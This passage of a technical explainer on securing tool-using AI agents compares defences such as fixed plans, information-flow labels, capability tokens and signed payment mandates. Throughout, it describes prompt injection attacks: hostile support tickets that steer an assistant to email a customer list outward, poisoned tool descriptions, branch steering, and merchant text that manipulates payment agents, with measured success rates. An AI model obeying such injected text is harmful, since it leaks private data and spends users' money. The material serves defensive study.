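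If a plan has branches, an attacker can also try to control which one runs. Foerster and colleagues tricked their agent with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and was taken to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. A support assistant that sorted tickets into invoice requests, refund requests and everything else would have the same weakness, because a customer can word a ticket to reach any of the three branches. The developer should therefore ensure that each branch would be acceptable if a stranger chose it. For example, it would be acceptable to send customers their own invoices, but not to pay refunds without a limit.

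A plan fixed in advance, as CaMeL's design requires, can still let an attacker choose the tool calls. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's privileged model solved this by writing a loop that went through the instructions in the file and called whichever tool each one required, so the file's author chose the calls. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies off. A user request such as "Do what this ticket asks" could lead the model to write the same kind of program.

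### Attacks on values, and who writes the policies

An attacker who can't add a call can still try to change the arguments of one that the plan contains. The study of data injection on GPT-5.2 tested 108 attacks of this sort, in which text from a stranger passes itself off as information the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of a message's author. The results differ sharply from those for injected instructions:

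| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's two models, without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking and policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking and policies | 0% |

Fixing the plan stopped only about half of these attacks. The policies added little in the normal setting because a bug made the interpreter lose the record of where a value came from when the quarantined model extracted it from a tool's result. The strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

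Garby and colleagues found other gaps in CaMeL's records. For example, a secret can affect a variable by causing the program to skip a line, and the interpreter doesn't record the effect of a line it never ran. These gaps are faults in ordinary code, which a programmer can find and repair. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound, a kind of proof nobody can give for a model's judgement.

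Their agent also completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It does this by letting the plan specify, before any model reads the data, that a particular untrusted value can be treated as trusted. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had seen the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to prevent. That seems fair, since a user who makes such a request gives the file's author control of the payment.

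CaMeL's developers list the need for someone to write its security policies among its main limitations. Writing them is easy for the support assistant, because one rule about recipients covers the dangerous tool. It is much harder for a host where users add servers as they like, since each new tool needs a rule from someone who understands both the tool and the company. Asking the user whenever no rule applies would bring back the approval prompts that testers in Anthropic's study mostly clicked through. Willison, who admires CaMeL, is "deeply nervous" about any design that makes end users think about security policies.

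Even with perfect policies, the quarantined model still writes the content of Dana's email. A hostile ticket could make the summary omit a serious complaint, or tell Dana that the auditors are waiting for the customer list and that her manager has approved sending it. The program would deliver this summary to the right address under the right subject, and Dana could then send the list herself. No plan can guarantee that a summary is accurate, but the host can reduce the danger by summarising each ticket separately and marking the text as customers' words.

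### What a protocol has to supply

A planner needs a description of a tool's output format before the tool runs. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a result by reading it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a result it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in both of their benchmarks. In MCP, output schemas are optional, and the tutorial's host doesn't pass them to the model. A protocol meant for fixed plans would make output schemas compulsory.

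Narrow types are also safer than strings. If the ticket server returned a ticket's status as one of four permitted words, the program could safely branch on it without a quarantined model, provided each branch was acceptable. The ticket's body would still have to be a string.

Error messages need similar treatment. A host with a fixed plan can't show an error's explanation to the privileged model without letting the server influence the plan, but the program can branch on the flag that marks an error. With a standard set of error codes, the program could also distinguish a badly formatted date from a missing ticket. A fixed plan makes state handles safer because the program keeps them in variables, where a ticket that mentions another draft can't replace them.

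Tool definitions have to stay the same between planning and execution. A program that calls `send_mail` is safe only if `send_mail` still does what it did when the planner chose it. A host can store the definitions that the user approved and refuse to run a plan if any of them has changed. A protocol could make this easier by giving each definition a fingerprint. This check doesn't detect a server that keeps the definition but changes the code behind it.

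The design still depends on trust in the server, because the privileged model also has to read the tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues count those descriptions among the trusted information that may determine the plan. If a host copies them straight from a server, a hostile server can include a request for an extra step in its description, and the privileged model may write that step into the program. The poisoned descriptions in the MCPTox tests, and Han's compatibility note, would reach the privileged model before any ticket did. The host therefore needs descriptions that someone has reviewed or that the company has written itself. This would take perhaps an afternoon for two servers, but a user who installs servers from a public list would have to do it, or rely on someone else to do it, for every server.

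## Labelling data by source and checking where it flows

A plan fixed in advance suits tasks whose steps the user can foresee. For other tasks, a host can let the model choose each step after reading the last result, and have ordinary code check every call before it goes out. For this check, the host keeps two labels for every piece of data outside the text, where no ticket can alter them. The provenance label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the secrecy label records who may read it. CaMeL's interpreter keeps similar records, but only for values in a program that a model wrote beforehand.

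Computer scientists call this information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, links the use of this method in agents to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

### Two orders and a rule

The best-documented version for agents is FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Its simplest provenance order has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and its simplest secrecy order also has two, public (L) and secret (H). In both, the second level is the more restrictive. Data computed from several sources gets the most restrictive label among them, an operation called a join and written ⊔:

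T ⊔ U = U  L ⊔ H = H

A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted web page is untrusted, and a summary of a public page and a secret file is secret.

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for the support assistant, because Dana may read every ticket but a customer may read only their own. FIDES can replace the secrecy levels with a set of permitted readers. Joining two labels then keeps only the readers who appear in both sets. If customers A and B each wrote a ticket, the readers of a summary of both are:

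{staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}

Before each call, the host compares the labels with a policy for that tool. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, two policies are enough for most practical situations:

1. *Trusted action*: the model chose the call when its context window held only trusted data.
2. *Permitted flow*: everyone who would receive the data is already allowed to read it.

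A tool that changes something, such as one that deletes tickets, has to satisfy the first policy. A tool that sends data out has to satisfy at least one of the two. If a call fails this check, the host blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

A trusted action is allowed to send secret data to somebody who isn't on the list of readers because users sometimes need to share such data, for instance by sending the customer list to the company's auditors. If no untrusted text could have influenced the decision, the host can reasonably assume that the user meant it.

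### The running example with its labels

The host might label the support assistant's data like this:

| Data | Provenance | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | Anyone |
| Dana's address in the company directory | T | Staff |
| One customer's ticket | U | Staff and that customer |
| All of today's tickets together | U | Staff |
| The customer list | T | Staff |

Suppose the host puts the tickets straight into the context window, as the tutorial's host does. The window's label becomes (U, staff), and so does the label of everything the model writes afterwards. The two policies then give these results:

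| Call that the model proposes | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the summary to Dana | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Mail the customer list to the outside address | No | No | Blocked |
| Mail the summary to a false address for Dana | No | No | Blocked |
| Mail a corrected invoice to the customer who asked for it | No | No | Blocked |
| Delete a ticket | No | Doesn't apply | Blocked |

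The host blocks both the theft of the customer list and the email to the false address, however the tickets are worded. The drawback is that the user might have wanted either of the calls in the last two rows.

The permitted-flow policy limits what a prompt injection can achieve but, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prevent injection. A hostile ticket could still make the assistant send Dana a misleading email. The permitted-flow policy in FIDES also rejects any message that contains an untrusted link, because an attacker could have the assistant write a secret into the web address, and opening the link would send the secret to the attacker's server.

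Secrets can also leak through the agent's choices. If the assistant searched the web only when a customer's account was overdue, anyone who could observe the search would learn something about the account, even if the search terms were harmless. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers direct copying of data but not this kind of leak. Closing the gap would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. Leaving it open seems a sensible compromise for the support assistant, where the main danger is someone stealing the whole list.

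### How one ticket marks the whole conversation

The host blocked the corrected invoice because the context window also held other customers' tickets. The model may have ignored those tickets when it wrote the invoice email, but the host can't reliably tell, so it has to assume that everything in the window influenced everything the model wrote. Since a join never makes a label less restrictive, a single untrusted ticket makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, and each new secret shrinks the set of permitted readers.

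Researchers have tried to estimate which messages influenced an output and to apply only those messages' labels to it. This allows some calls that would otherwise be blocked, but if the estimate comes from a model's judgement, the host is again relying on a model.

FIDES instead keeps restrictive data out of the context window in the first place. For the email to Dana, it would work as follows:

1. The model calls the ticket-reading tool. The host compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the context window. Ticket numbers are trusted, so the model receives them. The host stores each ticket's body in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
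2. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variables. The host stores the summary in a new variable, with the joined labels of everything that went into it.
3. The model calls `send_mail` with Dana's address and the name of the summary variable. The host checks the labels, replaces the name with the text and sends the email.

The context window remains trusted, so the email passes as a trusted action. The quarantined model can't turn a customer's words into trusted data, because its output inherits the labels of its input. *SPA* (2026), a later system that protects agents across a series of requests, follows the same rule.

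Unlike the planner in CaMeL, the model in FIDES can read the contents of a variable. The context window then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later tool calls. A less restrictive option is for the model to read only a narrow answer from the quarantined model, such as "yes" or "no" to whether any ticket reports an outage. Willison's two-model design also allows this. FIDES can record in the label that the answer carries only one bit, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. A stranger who writes a ticket could still determine the answer, so both answers must lead to safe actions, as with a branch in a fixed plan.

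### What selective hiding recovers

Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both now old models. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Model and design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation labelled | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
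| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, whole conversation labelled | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Labelling the whole conversation cut o1's average completion rate from 84% to 44%, and hiding untrusted values raised it to 61%. The exception was Travel, where hiding data helped little because many tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked no secrets. Hiding data there also gave the model more chances to mix up its variables.

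Some of the remaining failures are what a careful user would want. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against GPT-4o with no defence, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with them switched on. AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three failures, but Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand. They excluded calls that the host had stopped, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as by getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

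The labels in this experiment were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to choose its labels without a list of future attacks. That can be hard. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without reading the untrusted description. The amount was labelled as trusted even though anyone who sends the user money can choose it.

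#### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

Comparing completion rates may be unfair to label checking. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential call, so their completion rates depend on a great deal of human help. They counted the approvals that agents needed in completed AgentDojo tasks. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. Labelling the whole conversation reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with about the same number of tasks completed.

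Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that doesn't break the policies. Before the model reads a piece of untrusted data, it can also ask the user to *endorse* the data, and this endorsement makes the data trusted. For a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With nobody available to approve anything, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that asks every time.

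Users should also read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, given how often tired testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. But an endorsement carries more risk than an approval, because a user who endorses a ticket after skimming it gives its author the same authority as the user for the rest of the task. In the experiment, users were assumed to make the right decision each time.

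*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) assesses FIDES more harshly. It presents NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs how data moved through an agent after the agent has finished. On a new benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed flows and false alarms. However, NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark, and FIDES deliberately assumes more influence than there may have been, which can produce false alarms without letting an attack through. NeuroTaint also runs too late to block a call. It does address a real weakness, though, by tracking where text came from even after an agent saves it to memory and retrieves it later. A host that saved a ticket without its label would have no reason to distrust the ticket when retrieving it the next day.

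### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol has nothing like these labels. A server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool, all of which describe the tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | No |
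| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The defaults are sensibly pessimistic, since a host should assume that an undescribed tool is dangerous. But many servers provide no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026.

The specification requires hosts to treat all four hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers' post answers that a host can skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server, or warn the user before a destructive call. It can also feed the hints into a policy, such as one that blocks open-world tools once the agent has read private data. But the post adds that most hosts treat installing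 a server as proof that the user trusts it, and don't distinguish any further.

The maintainers acknowledge that hints don't help a model resist injected text and that "an untrusted server can lie", for instance by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. They add that a tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session, which no hint on a single tool can describe. For anything that needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing.

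Even with accurate hints, the support assistant's host would have too little information. `openWorldHint` covers both a tool that brings in strangers' text and one that sends data out. It also applies to the whole tool, so it can't mark a ticket's body as untrusted and its number as trusted. A host that blocked open-world calls after reading tickets would prevent the theft of the customer list but also block the summary for Dana.

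### SEP-1913

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labelling the data itself, in Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913). Morrow summarised the proposal in November 2025 in the discussion of a related one, *SEP-1862*. His summary lists annotations for sensitive data, private data, data from the open world and suspected malicious activity, along with an attribution field for the source. A server could label each item in a result separately, so one search could return both trusted and untrusted documents.

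The labels would also travel with later requests. Under the proposed rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no warning stays on once any source has set it, and attributions accumulate. These rules are effectively joins, and would likewise tend to mark an entire conversation.

The proposal would help an honest ticket server, which could mark customers' words as coming from the open world and the customer list as private. It would help less with identifying permitted readers. The host can't distinguish Dana from a stranger using only the facts that the list is private and that `send_mail` reaches the outside world. It would also have to check the company directory.

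The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of 20 April 2026 listed SEP-1913 as a "Draft", and the July 2026 revision of the specification doesn't include the proposal's fields. In late November 2026, the page for the charter's interest group still listed whether tool responses should carry annotations at all as an open question. The project therefore hadn't adopted the proposal by then, although its security group still counted it among its interests.

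Adoption would take several more steps. The Model Context Protocol rules require a sponsor, normally a working group, before formal review begins, and the tool annotations group is an interest group, which can only make recommendations. A proposal with no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, though finding one later can revive it. The proposal also needs a working prototype, and Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, writing as kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, has submitted a first version in Python. Developers of hosts can't yet expect servers to supply these labels.

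### Asking before data passes between servers

A cruder approach is to treat each server as one source and ask the user before data from one reaches another. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) includes this requirement in AttestMCP, a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). AttestMCP also has servers present certificates for their capabilities and sign their messages. It marks sampling requests, in which a server asks the host's model to write something, but this matters less now because the MCP project has since deprecated sampling.

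To measure what isolation costs, Maloyan and Namiot compared three settings:

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user seems worthwhile, since it halves the attack success rate and loses about seven tasks in a hundred. Telling the model in the system prompt never to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, and 47.2% of attacks still succeeded. Certificates and signatures add a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the host has stored the certificate, which is small compared with the half a second to two seconds a model typically takes to respond.

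The security figures need more caution. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all long out of date. The paper also gives two different results for what appears to be the same setting. AttestMCP asks the user by default, so the rate for attacks between servers should be 31.7%, but the evaluation of the full extension reports 8.7%, the same as the rate for never allowing data to pass. The headline result, a fall from 52.8% to 12.4% across all attacks, includes that lower figure. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read every prompt carefully, though they acknowledge that real users may get into the habit of clicking "Allow".

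The support assistant example shows a deeper problem with consent between servers. The user's task requires data from the ticket server to reach the mail server, so the user has to agree. If that consent covers the pair of servers, it also covers the email with the customer list, because the list comes from the ticket server too. If the host instead asks about every call, the user must again spot a strange address in a confirmation box. A reader label avoids both problems because it applies to the data and the recipient, whichever servers the data passes through.

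### Labels that a host can assign without the server

A malicious server can mislabel its own data, for example by marking a stranger's text as trusted or a confidential file as public. AttestMCP's signatures would only prove which server applied the wrong label.

Fortunately, many labels don't have to come from the server. In the FIDES experiments, the labels came from wrappers, short pieces of code around each tool on the agent's side. A host could do the same with MCP today:

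| Fact to record | Can the host establish it alone? |
|---|---|
| The user typed this text | Yes, from its own input box |
| This result came from the ticket server | Yes, from the connection |
| Ticket bodies are untrusted | Yes, with a rule for that field |
| Only staff may read the customer list | Yes, with a rule for that tool |
| Dana belongs to the staff | Yes, from the company directory |
| Customer A wrote this ticket | No, only the server has the record |
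| This file is less secret than the server's other files | No, unless the host has its own list |

When the host lacks a fact, it can use the more restrictive label, though this blocks more calls. *APPA* (2026), another system for labelling agents' data, takes a similar approach to tools without full annotations, so any call that passes its checks with partial labels would also pass with complete ones.

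A host can also accept a server's labels without having to believe them, if it joins each one with its own label for that server:

final label = host's label ⊔ server's label

Suppose the host has labelled everything from a newly installed server as (U, staff), and the server marks a document as trusted and readable by anyone. The final label is (U ⊔ T, staff ∩ anyone) = (U, staff). The server can make its data more restricted but never less, so false labels can at worst get legitimate calls blocked. For a server that the company runs itself, the host could start from (T, anyone), so that the server's own labels apply unchanged. A proposal like SEP-1913 would be useful for company-run servers, and also safe for newly installed ones if hosts combined labels this way.

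Labels can't restrict what a server does with data it has received. Every tool call sends its arguments to a server, so a dishonest mail server could copy each message to an attacker while delivering it correctly to Dana. The host should therefore count the server's operator among the recipients when it checks whether a flow is permitted.

Tool descriptions are harder for labelling to handle, as they are for a fixed plan. The FIDES experiments assume that descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned ones. FIDES gives the list of tools its least restrictive label, so if a hostile server's description contained an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, the context window would still count as trusted, and the host would allow the email as a trusted action. The same would happen with text from a server's `instructions` field.

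A host could accurately label unreviewed descriptions as untrusted. But it can't hide them from the model, so the context window would be untrusted before the user typed anything. The support assistant could still mail Dana her summary as a permitted flow, but it would need the user's approval to delete a ticket, even if no customer had written anything hostile.

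## Carrying authority in credentials instead of text

Labels and fixed plans both depend on what the model had read before it chose an action. A host can instead require each call to come with a credential that permits it, regardless of what the model has read. The model can still propose any call, but text in a ticket or a tool description can't create the credential.

### Capabilities

Computer scientists call such a credential a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and permits a particular action on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to operating systems research and presents it as an answer to the confused deputy problem. In its account, a confused deputy fails to distinguish naming a thing from having authority over it.

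Hardy's compiler used its own permissions to open whatever debugging file a user named. With capabilities, the user would instead hand over a token for a file that the user may write to. The compiler would use that token for the debugging output and its own token for the usage statistics. A user who had learned the billing file's name would gain nothing, because the name comes with no permission to write.

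A customer who writes a ticket can likewise type a string that looks like a token, but can't produce the issuer's signature without the issuer's secret key.

A host that holds tokens for everything the user may do, and attaches whichever one fits the call the model proposes, has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. The tokens help only if the host holds just the ones the current task needs.

### One mail, to Dana, within the hour

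Before the model reads any ticket, the support assistant's host looks up Dana in the company directory and requests two tokens from the company's issuing service. One permits the host to read today's tickets. The other contains these fields and the issuer's signature:

```json
{ "agent": "support assistant",
  "session": "this task",
  "server": "mail server",
  "action": "send_mail",
  "to": "Dana's address in the directory",
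  "calls": 1,
  "expires": "one hour from now" }
```

Most of these fields have a counterpart in *AgentCap* (2026), a system that puts a gateway between agents and tools. When the host presents a token with a call, the gateway checks the following:

1. The issuer's signature is valid.
2. The token has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.
3. The token has at least one call left.
4. The agent presenting the token is the one it names.
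5. The call matches the permitted action and resource.

Any program with the issuer's public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Counting calls is harder because a signed token doesn't change with use. The gateway has to keep its own count, and two gateways with separate counts could each let an email through on a token that allows only one.

The hostile ticket can now do much less. The host has no token for reading the customer list, and its only mail token works only for Dana's address, so the email to the outside address fails even if the model follows every instruction in the ticket. The ticket with the false address for Dana also fails. A poisoned tool description is equally limited, since it can change what the model proposes but not which tokens exist.

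Text can still influence anything the token doesn't restrict. This token doesn't restrict the subject or body, so a hostile ticket can distort Dana's summary or get the model to use its single call on a useless message.

The keys that sign tokens also need protection. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping them in a separate software module that returns only signed or encrypted results. The model never receives a key, so hostile text can't make it reveal one. A host should keep its tokens away from the model in the same way, especially bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

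#### Passing on part of an authority

An agent that delegates work to another agent should be able to pass on some of its authority, but never more than it has. In AgentCap, a delegated token must cover the same action and resource as its parent, allow no more calls, expire no later and permit fewer further delegations. These conditions apply to each new token separately, so they don't by themselves stop an agent with one call left from giving one call each to two others. The gateway also has to count both calls against the original token's limit.

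*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. For the support assistant, the chain might be:

code₀ = HMAC(issuer's secret, token number)
code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "mail only to Dana")
code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "only within the hour")

The agent passes on the token number, the two restrictions and code₂. The recipient can add a restriction by computing code₃. It can't remove one, because that would require an earlier code, which it can't compute from code₂. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recompute the chain and detect any missing restriction.

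### What the receiving server has to check

The 2026 survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that systems should authorise each action when the agent calls the tool, instead of granting broad trust at the start. This applies Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a place for such checks. Since July 2026, it has treated credentials as part of each request rather than part of the connection, and a server may list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. The credentials normally come from OAuth, a standard that lets an application use somebody's account without the password. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "send mail". A scope that broad permits both the email to Dana and the email with the customer list.

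*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision made it harder to misuse credentials across organisations. For example, a client must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. Under the revision, a client that requests further scopes during a task should also keep the ones it requested earlier. This suits long tasks, but it lets an agent's authority grow as the agent reads more text, whereas the rule David C reported would shrink that authority.

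A token should also name the one server that may accept it. Any server that receives a token can copy it, so without this restriction, a dishonest ticket server could try the token for reading tickets on other servers.

#### Approving the exact arguments

When a user approves a call, the approval should apply only to the arguments that the user saw. The host can enforce this with a hash, a short value computed from the input that changes if any character of the input changes. For an email, the host finalizes the recipient, subject and body, displays them in full, and stores the user's approval with a hash of all three. The server computes the hash again from the call it receives and refuses the call if the hashes differ. If the model changed the recipient after the user clicked "Allow", the call would need a new approval.

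An MCP server could build something similar from existing parts. When it requests the user's input, it can include a `requestState` string, which the client returns when it repeats the call. The mail server could put a signed hash of the arguments in that string and refuse the repeated call if the arguments have changed. But it would still rely on the host to report truthfully that a person had agreed. For stronger evidence, something that the model can't control has to sign the approval.

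### Handles that work as keys

The Model Context Protocol page advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat a state handle as a name and not a capability, a distinction that Hardy's compiler lacked. However, the page marks its guidance on handles as non-normative, so a server can conform without following it. The page's general requirement for proper access controls is binding but doesn't mention handles.

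On a server without authentication, the handle is a bearer token, a capability that works for anyone who has it, and it is in the model's context window. Hostile text might get the model to include the handle in an email or a web address. An attacker could also create a draft and put its handle in a ticket, with an instruction to continue the work there. The assistant might then write private text in the draft, and the attacker could read it with the same handle. Long random handles are hard to guess, but they don't prevent either of these attacks.

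A token is safer if it works only with a key that the host holds, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. Google's protocol for agent payments does this.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made in the user's absence, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard to develop standards for purchases by agents. Researchers were still testing version 0.2 in September 2026.

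AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on signed authorisations, called mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for how the user pays.

If the user is present, a purchase works as follows. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with its contents and price. The agent drafts both mandates, each with a hash of that checkout. A program called the trusted surface, which must not use a language model, shows them to the user and signs them after the user agrees. (In one variant, it signs with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, so everyone else has to trust that company.)

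A user who will be away approves open mandates, which contain constraints instead of a finished purchase. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the matching private key. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular checkout. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample open mandate that permits one pair of gold trainers from one merchant and expires after an hour, much like the token for Dana's email.

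| Who checks | What they receive | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | It matches the checkout that the merchant signed, and any limits on merchants and items |
| Credential provider, and the payment network where one applies | Payment Mandate | Its signatures, and any limits on amount and payee |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment credential | It covers this checkout |

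All of these checks must run in ordinary code. The agent's model still works out what the user wants, drafts the mandates and chooses a product within the limits.

To prevent one open mandate from being spent twice, AP2 requires the "non-deterministic portion of the Shopping Agent", presumably the model, to avoid signing overlapping purchases. Providers, networks and processors MAY reject them. "Non-deterministic" may be a mistake for "deterministic", but either way the only compulsory check is inside the agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker. A compulsory counter at the credential provider would be better.

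### Attacks on AP2

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) described what was apparently the first published prompt injection attack on AP2, tested on version 0.1. It observed that a mandate can be correctly signed and still rest on untrustworthy information. Louck, Dvir and Stulman then attacked version 0.2 through merchant-written product descriptions in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026).

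Their first attack is a confused deputy attack. The sample agent looks up payment methods by sending the wallet an email address, and the attack used an instruction in a product description to make it send another user's address as well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's documented default model, this exposed the other user's card label, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", in 90% of 50 scenarios. Mandates could not prevent this because the lookup happens before a cart exists. The remedy is for the wallet to identify the user from the login session instead of accepting an address from the agent. The wallet then returns a single-use token that works only for that session, cart and merchant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop the leak, but would not stop a token from being reused elsewhere.

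Other descriptions changed the purchase itself. AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves the mandates' constraints empty, and the protocol's software counts an empty list as no violation. This would matter less if users checked every detail of the final cart. The sample agent for absent users does set a list of payees and a price range, so Louck and colleagues applied those two constraints to successful attacks on 27 models:

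| What the attack changed | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the payment | 634 | The payee list blocked all |
| The price | 534 | A ceiling at the displayed price blocked all |
| An extra item, at the same total | 597 | Neither constraint blocked any |
| A costlier product | 567 | A tight ceiling blocked all, but a generous one would not |

This test left out AP2's constraint on line items, which should also catch an extra item listed on its own line, because everything in the checkout has to match the user's list. These are good results for deterministic checks, as long as someone fills in the constraints.

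In the last attack, the merchant falsely claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. The rate was at least 23.3% for all 17 Google models. It was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Structural checks could not detect the attack because the cart contained a real product at its displayed price, and in a further test they accepted all 68 manipulated carts. A signature can prove that the user agreed to buy the more expensive product, but not that the agent's stated reason for recommending it was true.

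### Who turns a request into authority

Somebody has to translate a request like "mail the summary to Dana" into a specific permission, such as sending one email to one address within an hour. CAPMAS trains a model to infer the necessary permissions from a user's free-form request. That model can make mistakes, but a ticket can't influence it unless the model reads tickets as well as the user's words. If it does, an attacker can try to influence which tokens the host receives, and the system again relies on a model to resist hostile text.

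In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a test version of AP2, which they built because no complete public deployment existed. The user asked for a camera for at most $50. The merchant claimed in its catalogue that such a purchase might need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee would be decided at checkout. The agent therefore drafted an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The trusted surface presented the extra $30 as headroom, and the user approved. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

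The attack needed a badly configured agent, whose instructions let it accept deviations that seemed justified by the context. So it doesn't show that a careful deployment would fail. But AP2 doesn't specify how an agent interprets the user's task, so a developer could make this mistake and still conform to the protocol.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the mandate with the user's limit. They also recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and sign only what it displayed. For this to work, the surface has to get the $50 limit directly from the user, perhaps through a form. If the agent supplies the limit after reading the catalogue, both numbers the code compares may have been manipulated.

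The user of the support assistant can also make a request that nobody can narrow in advance, such as "do what this ticket asks". The ticket server could then grant authority through a token issued with each ticket, rather than through the ticket's text. The token would permit the host to send that customer's own invoices to the address on file. The model would still read the ticket and choose an action, but a hostile customer could obtain only what any customer is allowed to have. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* similarly limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain it acts for. MCP has no standard field for such tokens, so the company would have to define a format for its servers to share and keep the tokens out of the context window.

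### Too much authority or too many questions

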